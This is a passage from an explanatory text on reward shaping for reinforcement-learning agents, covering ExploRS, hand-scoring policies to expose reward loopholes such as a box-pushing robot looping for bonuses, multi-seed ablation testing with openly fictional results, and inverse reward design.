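The learned reward doesn't help until the agent reaches the goal, so using it alone doesn't reduce the number of steps. The bonus gets the agent to the goal, but the total of 1,240 steps is 20 times the bound of 62. That gap is consistent with a learner whose value estimates spread back one place at a time, whereas the learned reward can credit the whole route at once.

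ExploRS also learned faster than its separate parts on three small navigation tasks: a chain, four connected rooms, and a line on which the agent had to fetch the right key. Some versions placed a small distracting reward, worth 0.01, away from the real goal, which was worth 1. In the key task with this distraction, the full method still did best, but the learned reward alone did worse than no shaping because it reinforced the habit of collecting the small reward.

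Devidze and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were simple, that they had no principled way to balance the two added terms, and that they had not analysed how reliably training converges. ExploRS is also not potential-based, so there is no general guarantee that it preserves the best policy.

The designer must still decide which states to treat as similar. In the box-pushing task, counting the robot's positions would reward the robot for driving around the room. Counting the box's positions is better because it would reward the robot for pushing the box somewhere new, but this choice depends on knowing that the box matters.

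### Step 5: scoring policies by hand

Before training, the designer can write down a few policies and add up the reward each would earn. These should include one that does nothing, one that repeats whatever earns a bonus, one that takes the obvious but wrong route, and one that completes the task. This takes minutes and needs no learning algorithm.

Suppose the box designer's first draft gave 10 for delivery and 4 each time the box passed the end of the barrier in the right direction. A delivering robot first passes this point at step 50. A looping robot then pushes the box back and forth across it every 30 steps, for six crossings in 200 steps. Without discounting, the totals are:

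| Policy | Delivery reward only | With crossing bonus | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Hold the box against the barrier | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Loop across the end of the barrier | 0 | 24 | 7 |
| Take the detour and deliver the box | 10 | 14 | 17 |

The crossing bonus makes looping score higher than delivering. Training uses a discount, so the designer should also compare the discounted scores. At γ = 0.99, looping still scores higher, at 7.9 versus 6.5.

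The designer can also use the last column to test the code, because all three failing policies must earn exactly 7, with or without discounting. If they don't, the most likely mistake is that the potential is not zero when time runs out. For rewards too complicated to add up by hand, the designer can rank recorded attempts and compute the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

Totals can't show whether a potential misleads exploration, because a straight-line potential would pass the same test. The designer should also check how the shaping reward changes along the good route. As the box moves along the barrier, its straight-line distance from the mark grows from 1 m to 2.69 m, so with the straight-line potential the robot would lose 1.69 in shaping reward before gaining any. The route potential gives about 0.1 for every push along the route.

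This trace also shows a weakness in the robot-to-box distance term. At each corner, the robot has to back away from the box to get behind it, and the term penalises the first part of that movement.

### Testing again after training

After training, the designer removes or replaces one part at a time and trains again. The fictional results below are average success rates from the real starting position, over ten runs each.

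| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Easier starts, route potential and robot-to-box potential | 91% |
| Without the robot-to-box potential | 92% |
| Without easier starts | 71% |
| Without either potential | 35% |
| Straight-line distance instead of route distance | 22% |
| Sparse reward from the real start only | 0% |

The robot-to-box potential makes no detectable difference, so the designer drops it and has one fewer assumption to worry about. The route potential and the easier starts both help enough to keep. Straight-line distance does worse than no potential, as seemed possible from the trace.

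Changing the layout helps show whether a failure comes from the policy or the reward. When the barrier opens at the other end, the trained robot succeeds only 18% of the time. After retraining there with the same reward formula and a new map, it succeeds 90% of the time. The policy is therefore brittle, but the reward is not overfitted to the first layout, so the designer should vary the barrier during training without changing the reward. Retraining with a different algorithm gives 84% success, so the reward doesn't depend heavily on the choice of algorithm either.

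Testing with several seeds is essential, because a reward that creates a local optimum may trap only some runs. If it traps 30% of runs, a designer who trains three has about a 34% chance of seeing them all succeed and missing the problem. With ten runs, the chance is less than 3%. Testing the eight versions here with ten seeds each takes 80 training runs, or almost a week of computing at two hours per run. On a real robot, a designer might have to test only the two or three most doubtful changes.

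During every run, the designer should log each reward component next to the task metric. A component that rises while the metric stays flat is a likely cause of trouble. In this example, the designer can also check that the discounted total from the route potential is 6, as it must be in every episode from the standard start.

An adaptive shaping term needs more comparisons. Bahrpeyma proposes testing it against no shaping, the best fixed potential, and the same method with its adaptation frozen. Without the frozen version, researchers can't tell whether a gain comes from the adaptation or from what the term rewards. He also recommends tuning every method a similar amount and measuring how much a deliberately misleading signal hurts performance. He did not check how many published studies meet these proposed standards.

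### Inverse reward design: the written reward as evidence

Tests cover only the conditions that the designer thinks of. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to make robots cautious in other conditions. Their method has the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than a complete definition, and interpret it in light of the environment for which it was written.

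The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment. If w* is the true reward and w̃ the written one, the probability that the designer writes w̃ is proportional to

exp(β × true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

A larger β means a more reliable designer. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to combine this probability with its initial beliefs and work out how likely each possible true reward is.

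Suppose a designer writes a reward of −1 per step for a robot that trains on dirt and grass, and doesn't think of lava. The true reward might have no extra penalty for lava or a penalty of 6. Both would produce the same behaviour in training, so the written reward gives no evidence for one over the other. A robot that starts by assigning them equal probability will still do so after seeing the written reward.

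Now the robot meets lava. Crossing it takes four steps and going round takes eight:

| Route | If lava is harmless | If lava costs 6 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −4 | −10 | −7 | −10 |
| Around it | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot crosses the lava if it takes the written reward literally, and also if it maximises the average over the rewards the designer might have meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the route with the best worst case across those possible rewards, and in this example that route goes around the lava.

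The method was tested in a grid world with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. A robot using the method entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward. The method also helped when two sensors had always agreed in training but disagreed about lava. The designer's reward relied on one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have worked equally well in training, so the robot headed for a target on which both agreed. The method worked less well when a classifier first sorted the terrain into known types, because the classifier could mistake lava for one of them.

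The method is most useful against brittle behaviour in new surroundings. It assumes that the written reward produces good behaviour in training, so it is much less useful when the reward already fails there, as it did with the circling bicycle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled designers' errors as random, whereas most participants in the Hungry Thirsty study made the same kind of mistake.

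A cautious robot avoids unfamiliar things even if they are good. One suggested remedy is for it to ask the designer when it is unsure. The calculations require solving many planning problems, and the experiments used only rewards that were weighted sums of features.

A designer can use the idea without the calculations by writing down, next to the reward, the conditions it was designed for. The box reward was written for a flat floor, one barrier and a correct map. If the robot meets a ramp, it should stop and ask for help, because the reward wasn't designed for ramps.

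### When to shape by hand

Hand shaping is a sensible choice when three conditions hold. First, random exploration, easier starting states and demonstrations produce too few successes or require too many resources. Second, the designer has a measure of progress that stays correct when the agent must take a detour, such as route distance from a reliable map. Third, the designer can check the task metric separately from the shaped reward, preferably in a simulator where failures do no damage.

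The box task meets all three. A shortest-path potential likewise helped a great deal in the lava rooms.

If the measure of progress is doubtful, the designer should prefer a method that can correct it, such as optimistic starting estimates or a potential learned from the agent's own successes. If the sparse reward already trains a good policy in acceptable time, it is usually best not to add a shaping term. Adding one might shorten training somewhat, but the designer would then have to test everything it could change.
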